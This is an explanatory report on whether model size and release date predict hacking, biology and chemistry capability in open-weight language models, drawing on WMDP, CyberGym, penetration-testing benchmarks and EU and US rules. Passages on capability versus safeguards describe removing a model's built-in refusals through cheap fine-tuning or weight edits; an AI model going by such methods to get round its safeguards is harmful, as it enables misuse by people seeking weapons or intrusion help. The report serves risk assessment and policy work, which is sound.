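# How model size and release date relate to dual-use capability in open-weight language models

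## What do "dual-use capability", "model size" and "release date" mean here?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training gradually adjusts its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that store what the model has learned from its training data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat app or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are closed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models.

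Dual-use capability is skill at tasks that serve both legitimate work and serious misuse. For example, an engineer looking for a flaw in a web server to repair it does much the same work as an intruder trying to break in. Advice that helps a virologist keep cell cultures alive would also help someone grow a virus to cause harm. Researchers worry about this most in hacking, biology and chemistry, and have built most of their tests for those fields.

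Testing for such skill takes specialists and money, whereas a model's size and release date are usually listed on its download page. If those two facts predicted the skill well, a regulator or a network defender could sort models without testing each one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and noted that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others.

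### Why a release cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban an account, add a filter or withdraw the model altogether. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls, because people copy the files to other sites and private disks that the developer cannot reach. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. European law lets the European Commission order a developer to recall a model from the market, but the order could not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

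An open-weight release includes the model's weights. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch, but many releases that developers advertise as open leave these out. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it (continue its training on a small set of new examples).

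### Three measures of size

The simplest measure of model size is the total parameter count, the number of trained values in the file. It determines how much memory the model needs. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, 35 billion parameters take up about 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a good consumer graphics card. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 1.4 terabytes, which requires a rack of data-centre chips.

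Training compute measures the effort that went into those values, as the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The six comes from counting operations. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

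The European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute of several models in an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has less than a sixth as many parameters, 600 million, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, over one and a half times as many. Of the seven language models in the annex, the one with the most parameters used the least compute, and a model with one billion parameters used the most, nearly nine times as much.

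Training compute figures are rough, and the European Commission accepts an error of 30%. The Commission counts the operations a developer spends generating private synthetic text for training, including those spent on samples the developer discards. But the total may leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A small distilled model can therefore have a modest compute figure even though much of its skill comes from a far larger training run.

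The third measure is active parameters, which matters because of the mixture-of-experts design. In such a model, many layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to sit in memory, but only the chosen ones do any arithmetic for that token. In a name such as "35B-A3B", the first number is the total parameter count and the second is the active count. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* catalogue entry gives 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion in total and about 104 billion active, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

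Whether one model is larger than another can therefore depend on the measure. The table compares these two designs with a hypothetical dense model with 14 billion parameters. Its last column assumes that each model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a round number chosen only for comparison. It uses the active parameter count in the formula because inactive experts do no computation.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute on an assumed 20 trillion tokens |
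|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | about 1.2 × 10^25 |
| A 35B-A3B model | 35 billion | 3 billion | about 3.6 × 10^23 |
| A dense 14B model | 14 billion | 14 billion | about 1.7 × 10^24 |

The 35B-A3B model has two and a half times as many total parameters as the dense model, but less than a quarter as many active parameters, and it uses less than a quarter of the compute on the same data. A chart of score against size can therefore change shape depending on which measure of size it uses.

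Even the total parameter count is not always clear. Qwen's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, has 35 billion parameters according to its name but 57 billion according to its download page. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B launch*, an entry in a software directory, attributes the difference to about 20 billion parameters in lookup tables for short runs of tokens and 2 billion in a component that predicts several tokens at once. The entry is not a strong source, but its figures do add up to the listed total.

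### Release date

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in its own apps and through its API on 23 October 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported on 5 November that they were out. For nearly two weeks, K3.1 Pro was therefore in effect a closed model, which Moonshot could still have restricted or switched off.

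Which release date to use depends on the purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines treats a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether by API or download. For studying misuse, the date the weights are released is better, because that is when the developer loses control of the model. The choice also affects estimates of lag, the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches its score. A two-week difference in release date matters much more when the lag is two months than when it is a year.

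A bigger ambiguity is that a newly released model may be built on an older base model. Developers train in two stages. Pretraining on a vast amount of text produces a base model. Post-training then shapes its skills and conduct, for instance by rewarding it for solving coding tasks or declining harmful requests. Some developers publish the base model separately, as Qwen did with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which it offers for fine-tuning and research, not for direct conversation. Others post-train an old base again. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially more compute spent on post-training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, K3 was already in the news in August. A chart that plots K3.1 Pro at October or November therefore assigns that date to a base model that is at least some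 months older.

This kind of reuse is likely to matter more with time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more compute in the initial training still helps. Release date is a proxy for whatever changed since the last model, not a cause of capability in itself. The change might be better data, a better training recipe, more compute or another round of post-training, and a reader can't tell which from the date alone.

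### The kinds of test

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge are the easiest to run, and researchers in this field most often use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The test is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous part, such as general principles and preliminary steps. The question writers chose this approach, and removed items they judged too sensitive, because a public test of weapons knowledge could itself become a manual. Random guessing earns 25%, so a score of 30% indicates very little knowledge of the material. A high score is good evidence that a model has facts a weapons project would draw on, but much weaker evidence that it could put those facts in order, identify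 a step that had gone wrong, or get a beginner through the work.

Laboratory troubleshooting tests come closer to that. The tester describes a failed experiment, sometimes with a photograph of the result, and asks for the likely cause or the next thing to try. Good answers draw on practical knowledge that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. These tests can show that a model gives expert-level advice, but not whether a novice would understand the advice and carry it out, or could get the materials.

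To test hacking ability, testers use capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from security competitions. They hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website and give the model a command line, which it must use to break in and retrieve the string. These puzzles are convenient because a script can check the answer, and they require the model to act, not just recall. But each puzzle has a solution by design, most are small, and competitors publish their solutions online, where they may end up in training data.

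In exploit-building tests, the model has to write an exploit for a real flaw in real software. An exploit is an input that makes the program do what an attacker wants. Constantin reports that Moonshot runs an in-house test of this kind on its own models. Success means more than solving a puzzle because people use the program, but how much more depends on how much help the tester gives. If the tester describes the flaw, a good score is weak evidence that the model could find an unknown one.

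A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a whole attack. It might have to break into one machine, steal a password there and use it to get into the next, until it reaches a protected target. Of the tests on this list, this one looks the most like a real intrusion. However, ranges are expensive to build and run, so results tend to come from a few networks and a few attempts. Many ranges also lack defenders who would notice the intruder and respond, so a model that succeeds in them might still be stopped quickly in a defended network.

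On all of these tests, a success is easier to interpret than a failure. A working exploit shows that the model can build that exploit, but a failed attempt may reflect either a lack of skill or poor elicitation, meaning that the tester's prompts, tools or token budget (how much text the model may produce while working) did not bring out its full ability. None of these scores measures harm, which also requires a person with the intent and the means.

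### Capability and safeguards

A careless test confuses a model's ability to do a task with its willingness to do it when asked. A model that refuses every exploit-building task scores zero, the same as a model that cannot do any of them. Multiple-choice tests can avoid this problem because the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, without giving it a chance to refuse. To measure willingness, researchers use the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

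The distinction matters more for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can run filters on its own servers, but only safeguards trained into the weights are certain to come with a downloaded model. Özcan and colleagues note that users can undo these built-in safeguards by fine-tuning at minimal cost. Users sometimes weaken them by accident. A low compliance rate at release is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a closed model, which is why some developers try to keep the skill itself out of the weights.

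### Size as a legal stand-in for danger

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its parameter count. The model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and show high performance, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples included automated hacking and helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted it with safeguards.

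The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights under that order. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA treated models under 10 billion parameters as outside the definition but acknowledged that many highly capable open models were that small. It also warned that newer models below that threshold could come to match older ones above it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the parameter definition no longer applies.

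The European Union's AI Act uses compute instead. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in 2026 but kept that figure, which appears in the text as of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs.

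Once a model has this status, its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. People who modify a model are mostly free of these duties. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes far less than that. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

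The American and European definitions can classify the same model differently. A 35B-A3B model has tens of billions of parameters, so it would have met that part of the US definition. On the assumed 20 trillion tokens, its compute is about 1/28 of the European threshold, while Kimi K3.1 Pro would be just over it. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

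## Do larger models of the same generation score higher?

Both legal definitions rest on the premise that a larger model can do more. Testing this requires models that differ in little besides size, which in practice means models that one developer released within a few months of each other. Among such models, larger ones clearly score higher on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. In the two families with the best data, each tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. There is much less evidence on hacking tasks, and the effect of size is hard to distinguish.

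### Ten models on one knowledge test

The main measurement comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The team used WMDP to test five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. All ten are dense, so their total and active parameter counts are the same. The study mainly examines what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards, but it also reports each model's accuracy as released.

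For each question, the team calculated how likely the model was to begin its reply with A, B, C or D, and took the most likely of the four letters as its answer, without having the model write a reply. If a model would most probably open with an apology, but gives B a 3% chance and the other letters less, the method records B. The team also edited the weights to suppress refusals, and in the models where this worked, accuracy changed by at most two points, which suggests that the scores reflect knowledge. A drawback of the method is that models can't reason before they answer.

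| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84% | 64% | 63% |

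Within each family, every step up in size raised the score in all three subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the Llama biology scores as running from around 55% to about 85%. Since 405 is about 2.6 tenfold steps above 1, the average slope is

(85 − 55) / log₁₀(405) ≈ 30 / 2.6 ≈ 11.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters

The exact figure for the 1B model is 57%, which lowers the slope to 10.7. The same calculation gives Llama slopes of 12.7 points in chemistry and 10.0 in cybersecurity. For Qwen, whose largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest, the slopes are 15.3 in biology, 12.5 in chemistry and 13.4 in cybersecurity.

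Raw scores understate how much the models differ, because guessing earns 25%. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's biology score from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, so the largest answers about twice as many questions without guessing. From the smallest model to the largest, the corrected score rises from 15% to 49% in cybersecurity and from 20% to 64% in chemistry, more than tripling in both. The correction is crude, since a model can often rule out one or two options even when it can't identify the right one, but it shows that the subjects with the lowest scores had the largest relative gains.

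The link between size and score is much weaker across developers. Qwen's 32B model nearly matched Llama's 405B model in cybersecurity (61% against 62%) but trailed it by 12 points in chemistry. Differences in training data could easily explain why the gap varies by subject, so parameter count is a poor guide to capability when comparing models from different families.

### What could distort the slope

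The Llama family combines three versions, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which Meta released between July and December 2024, so part of the slope could come from release date. Dombrowski and colleagues also ran the 3.1 version of the 70B model, which scored 83%, 67% and 56% in the three subjects, within two points of version 3.3 each time. Mixing versions therefore probably has little effect on the scores, at least at that size.

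Distillation is a bigger problem because Meta trained the 1B and 3B models partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. Without this, the small models would presumably have scored lower and the slope would have been steeper.

The slope also doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of training compute. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text (D), compute (C) rises in proportion to parameter count (P), because C ≈ 6 × P × D. Comparing sizes within that family therefore shows only the combined effect of both.

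The gain from added parameters also shrinks as models grow. Llama's biology score rose by about 18 points per tenfold increase in size from 1B to 8B, about 10 from 8B to 70B, and about 4 from 70B to 405B. Newer models don't seem to be heading for the perfect score that a straight line would predict at 8 trillion parameters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b at just over 86% in biology, with a margin of error of about two points, so neither is clearly ahead of the older Llama 405B. Some of the remaining questions may be flawed. Chemistry scores have more room to rise, but the top ones are also close together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all between 77% and 78.2%. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 405B and came out two years later, yet it leads by only about four points.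 These reports may not have scored the test in the same way, so small differences between them mean little. The close scores are still good evidence that WMDP can no longer separate the strongest models.

The answer options may shrink the effect of size further, because a weak model can sometimes recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. *From Small to Large* (2026) provides evidence for this from medical exam questions rather than a misuse test, comparing a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. The larger models led by 8.7 points with the options shown and by 13.4 without them. Some of the larger models are closed and of undisclosed size. When open-weight models replaced two of them, the leads were 7.2 and 10.9 points.

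All of this makes the effect of size look smaller than it is, but leaked test questions would make it look larger. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding test questions to the training data of small models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, raised the larger models' scores more. WMDP is public, and if its questions are in training data, larger models may lead partly because they remember the test better.

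### A newer pair: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

The Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models date from 2024, and few developers since then have published hazard scores for several sizes of one model. Two mixture-of-experts models that OpenAI released together in August 2025 would suit a newer comparison, with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion total parameters (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). But OpenAI reports its biology and hacking tests only for the larger model, so the two can be compared only on general tests.

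The gap between gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b depends on what the test measures. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger model answered 16.8% correctly and the smaller one 6.7%. On GPQA Diamond, which has hard science questions, the larger model led by 80.1% to 71.5% without tools. The scores were closer on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (92.5% and 91.7%), and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs (62.4% and 60.7%). Extra reasoning could more than close the gap on SWE-bench Verified, where the smaller model at its highest reasoning setting beat the larger one at its medium setting by eight points.

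The architecture may explain why the two models differ a lot in factual recall but little in mathematics or coding. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). This would produce the observed pattern if facts are stored across all the parameters while reasoning depends on the computation a model does for each token.

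A controlled experiment supports this reading, though on general tasks and with small models. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many mixture-of-experts models from scratch on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the number of experts in each layer from 8 to 256 and the number the router picks from 2 to 16. Adding experts without changing how many the router picks raises the total parameter count but not the active count. As the team did this, scores on trivia questions kept improving, while scores on mathematical word problems improved up to a point and then fell. Among models that predicted their training text equally well, those that did more computation per token were better at mathematics, and neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the difference.

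The fall in mathematics performance may not carry over to commercial models. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, and their models with the most experts were trained on too little text for their size. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have over 500 tokens per parameter. The finding about recall looks better supported, since *MobileMoE* (2026), a study of models small enough for a phone, also found that mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones most in stored knowledge and reading comprehension.

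For misuse tests, this suggests that total parameters should predict WMDP scores better than active parameters do, and that the reverse should be true for hacking. Nobody seems to have tested the WMDP prediction directly.

One independent evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), seems to contradict OpenAI's figures. The larger model scored no higher than the smaller one on nearly half of ten general benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the smaller model scored 69% and the larger one 64%. OpenAI reported 80.4% and 85.9% respectively, even at the lowest reasoning setting. The larger model's score is more than 20 points below OpenAI's lowest figure for it, so the result probably reflects the test set-up more than the model. But many users also have imperfect set-ups, and for them the larger model may be no better.

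### Size on hacking tasks

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, University of Alicante, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent size comparison in hacking. It covers models that fit on a single graphics card and uses tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark built from real flaws in open-source software. The model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Such a crash is less than a working exploit, because an attacker would usually still have to turn it into control of the program.

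The team used ten tasks, with three runs per model on each. Only one generation, Qwen3.5, includes all four sizes. These are its results at full numerical precision, with the tasks split by difficulty:

| Model | Six easier tasks (18 runs) | Four harder tasks (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14 solved | 0 solved |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12 solved | 0 solved |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 solved | 1 solved |
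| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 13 solved | 1 solved |

García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the harder tasks require the 27B model. The Qwen3.5 results are too weak to support that, since a difference between one success in twelve runs and none could easily be luck. In the next generation, Qwen3.6, the 35B-A3B model solved four of the twelve harder runs, as many as the 27B. The team tested no 4B or 9B model from the newer generations, so it remains unclear whether a small, up-to-date model could solve the harder tasks.

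Results on the easier tasks are better, though still modest, evidence that size helps. The 27B model had 17 successes, compared with 12 to 14 for the others, but two of the six tasks accept almost any file as a solution, and the 9B model did slightly worse than the 4B. Model generation made a bigger difference than size. The team also ran compressed versions of some models. Including those, the best result for a 27B model on the harder tasks rose from two successes in Qwen3.5 to eight in Qwen3.8.

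The study also helps separate the effects of total and active parameters, because the 35B-A3B model has the most total parameters of the four models but the fewest active ones, at 3 billion. At full precision it solved 14 of its 30 runs, the same as the 4B model and four fewer than the 27B, which is consistent with the idea that active parameters matter more for this kind of work. The other results are less clear. With the compressed Qwen3.5 versions included, the 35B-A3B solved 47 of 90 runs and the 27B solved 54, and in Qwen3.6 the two tied at 21 of 30. These results suggest that the mixture-of-experts model performs somewhat below a dense model of similar total size, but well above what would be expected from 3 billion active parameters. It also finishes much sooner, with a median run on the harder tasks of 9 minutes in Qwen3.5, against 46 for the dense model.

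In almost every run whose log the team read, the model named the right function and correctly explained the flaw. The failures came in building the file, so knowledge of the flaw doesn't explain why some runs did better than others. In one run, a 27B model submitted 243 different files to an image program, which rejected them all before reaching the flawed code because each began with the same wrong byte. A model from a later generation made the same mistake 27 times before it inspected its own output and fixed the byte.

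In a larger set of trials, the model with the most parameters came fourth out of six. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) tested six open-weight models on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for security training. McGrath, who works at the security firm TrustedSec, gave each model 100 attempts at each of eight challenges, or 4,800 runs in all. The largest model, Nemotron 3 Super, which McGrath lists at about 87 billion parameters, had a 92.0% success rate. Models with 31, 27 and 24 billion parameters scored higher, at 98.5%, 97.5% and 95.6% respectively. Qwen3 32B came last with 85.4%.

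This is weak evidence against an effect of size. The six models come from four developers and several generations, and the largest is less than four times the size of the smallest. If hacking scores rose with size as fast as WMDP scores do, the largest model would score only about six points higher than the smallest, and differences between developers could easily hide a gap that small. Most of the challenges were also too easy to distinguish the models. All six could describe Juice Shop's flaws from memory, and in one challenge nearly every success came from a shortcut that avoided the intended attack.

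McGrath also dropped several candidates before the final runs. Three of them, with 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters, couldn't reliably produce tool calls, the structured commands through which a model operates other software. That removed the smaller models from the comparison. Hacking might require some minimum model size, or the set-up may have been at fault. The 20-billion model was gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI warns that its models work properly only with a particular chat format.

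### Does size matter more on long tasks?

One reason to expect larger models to score higher is that a small advantage at each step can become a large one over a whole attack. If a task has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the whole task with probability pⁿ. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% finishes it 60% of the time. At fifty steps, the figures are 0.5% and 8%. In real attempts, a failed step doesn't always end the task, because a model can notice a mistake and try again. In the Alicante study, 31% of the runs whose first file failed succeeded later, and no model was much better at recovering than the others.

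Direct evidence from hacking is scarce. McGrath originally included challenges in which a model had to extract data from a database through a long chain of dependent requests. Qwen3.5 27B, the only model to seriously attempt them, failed all 256 times, and McGrath removed the challenges. The model had no way to keep notes, which may have made the tasks harder than necessary. Since only one model seriously attempted them and it never succeeded, the results can't be used to compare models of different sizes.

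General agent benchmarks, which don't test for misuse, offer some supporting evidence. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models with 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters on office-style tasks of increasing length. A 3B model was reliable at making a single tool call. On tasks where the next step depended on an earlier result, no open-weight model reliably reached a 60% pass rate. On the longest planning tasks, the best open-weight model was an 8B model, which scored 16%, while a 26B model scored zero. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 10%. Extra size didn't help with the longest tasks below about 32 billion parameters, because all the models scored near the bottom of the scale.

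The gap between larger and smaller models is clearer among stronger models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on desktop-computer tasks with an average of nine subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. A Qwen3.8 model with 125 billion parameters finished 55% of the tasks, and the 27B model of the same generation finished 32%. The larger model completed 1.4 times as many subgoals but 1.7 times as many whole tasks. In the hardest category, which used unfamiliar versions of Linux, it finished 2.6 times as many tasks. We would expect this pattern if small advantages build up over a long task.

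This comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and Wang and colleagues caution that the larger is a mixture-of-experts model and the smaller a dense one, so size may not explain the whole gap. Across developers and generations, parameter count predicted performance poorly on these tasks too. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, finished 39% of the tasks, and an older Qwen model with 122 billion finished 17%.

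## How much more can a newer model of the same size do?

A newer model often beats an older one with many times its parameters, so a fair test of the effect of release date has to compare models of the same size. On general benchmarks, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score fell about tenfold in a year. There is less evidence from hacking tests, but it shows the same trend. The clearest case is a pair of models with the same number of parameters that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released two months apart. The second more than doubled the first one's scores for building exploits.

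### Five thousand models on one leaderboard

The broadest measurement comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. It uses scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each score is the model's average on six tests of general ability, including instruction following, mathematics, multi-step reasoning and graduate-level science. None is a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

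For a given score and date, Puri took the models that exceeded the score, sorted them by size and read off the 25th percentile, the size below which a quarter of them fall. If 40 models qualify, this is roughly the size of the tenth smallest. Using the very smallest would let a single odd model decide the result. Puri did this for five scores from 30% to 50% and fitted an exponential curve to each. The size needed fell at every level, and for a score of 35% it fell about tenfold in a year. If the fall was steady, the size needed halved every

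12 × log 2 / log 10 ≈ 3.6 months

At that rate, a score that takes 70 billion parameters today would take about 7 billion a year from now. At four bits per parameter, the memory needed would drop from 35 gigabytes to 3.5 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop has that much.

The tenfold figure applies to models of middling ability, since the best on the leaderboard scored 52%. The year it covers probably ended around May 2025, because Puri's paper, though published in January 2026, cites many online sources accessed that month.

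The percentile depends on which models people upload, which is a weakness of the method. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good 7-billion-parameter model, the 25th percentile can fall even though the smallest model that reaches the score is no smaller than before. Puri repeated the analysis on each of the six tests separately and found similar trends, which rules out a single unusual test as the cause but doesn't address this problem. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would exaggerate the fall.

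A second analysis covers only Meta's Llama models. The first problem affects it less because it follows one developer's models at roughly constant size. Llama models in every size range improved over time, and the ranges partly converged at a score of around 45%. They converged less on hazardous knowledge. In FAR.AI's WMDP results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama still scored nine points higher than the 8-billion one in biology, and the gap was larger in the other two subjects.

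Any conclusion about misuse from the leaderboard is therefore an inference. The inference is stronger for hacking, which draws on coding and multi-step reasoning, because these skills overlap with what the tests measure. Knowledge of pathogens or toxic chemicals depends more on stored facts. If facts are spread across all of a model's parameters, as the comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models suggested, the size needed for a given score on a knowledge test should fall more slowly than for a coding or reasoning test.

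### The densing law

Researchers led from Tsinghua University reached nearly the same rate by another route. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues defined the capability density of a model as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its score. To estimate it, the team trained small reference models, fitted curves that link size to test score, and used those curves to find the size that corresponds to a given score. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so if a 4-billion-parameter model does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

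The team then compared open-weight models by release date and found that the highest density so far doubled about every three months. In the updated version, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2025, the doubling time is 3.5 months. Over a year, density would grow by a factor of

2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8

which is very close to Puri's tenfold. The two results are not fully independent, because both studies used open-weight models from overlapping years and some of the same public tests. They do measure different things, though. Xiao and colleagues tracked the densest models, while Puri tracked a point a quarter of the way up the size range, and the agreement makes it less likely that either method produced the trend by itself.

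"Law" is too strong a word for a trend fitted to a few years of data. Three more years at this rate would give a model with about 56 million parameters the general ability of a 70-billion-parameter model, but a model that small could hardly store the facts needed for a test like WMDP. The estimate is more useful over a year or so, and for the kinds of task on which the researchers measured it.

### Newer against older on hacking tasks

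A few hacking tests compare model generations directly. In the University of Alicante study, the best result on the harder tasks for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 was four times that for Qwen3.5 at the same size. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance between equally good models, although the result comes from only four tasks.

In Noah Lebovic's April 2026 benchmark, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B outscored Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, a model from the previous generation with 11 times as many total parameters and nearly six times as many active ones. The benchmark consists of ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model tries to break into a system as a hired security tester would.

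Lebovic ran each scenario only once per model, so the ranking is uncertain. Two equally able models, each with a 50% chance of passing any scenario, would finish two or more passes apart about half the time after ten scenarios. The larger model might well come out ahead in a repeat. But even a rough tie would be a large gain for the newer generation, given the difference in size. It would also fit the Alicante results, in which Qwen3.6 35B-A3B did better on the harder tasks than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

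Neither comparison shows what changed between the Qwen generations.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Two models from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, come much closer to a controlled experiment. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It states in its *GLM-5.3* model card (2026) that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

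Z.ai held back the weights at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, the company gave access to selected security partners. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German report *GLM-5.3* (KIberblick, 2026).

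Published figures for GLM-5.3's size range from 320 billion parameters to more than 750 billion. The model card lists 753 billion. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) gives the same total, with 40 billion active per token, and identifies the 320-billion-parameter model as a separate release, GLM-5.3 Flash. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, traces another common figure, 744 billion, to Z.ai's description of the earlier GLM-5, which has the same architecture. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, which implies heavy compression, but it is still far more than a consumer graphics card holds.

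These are Z.ai's own results for the two models:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws in open-source software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full exploit, on 41 browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
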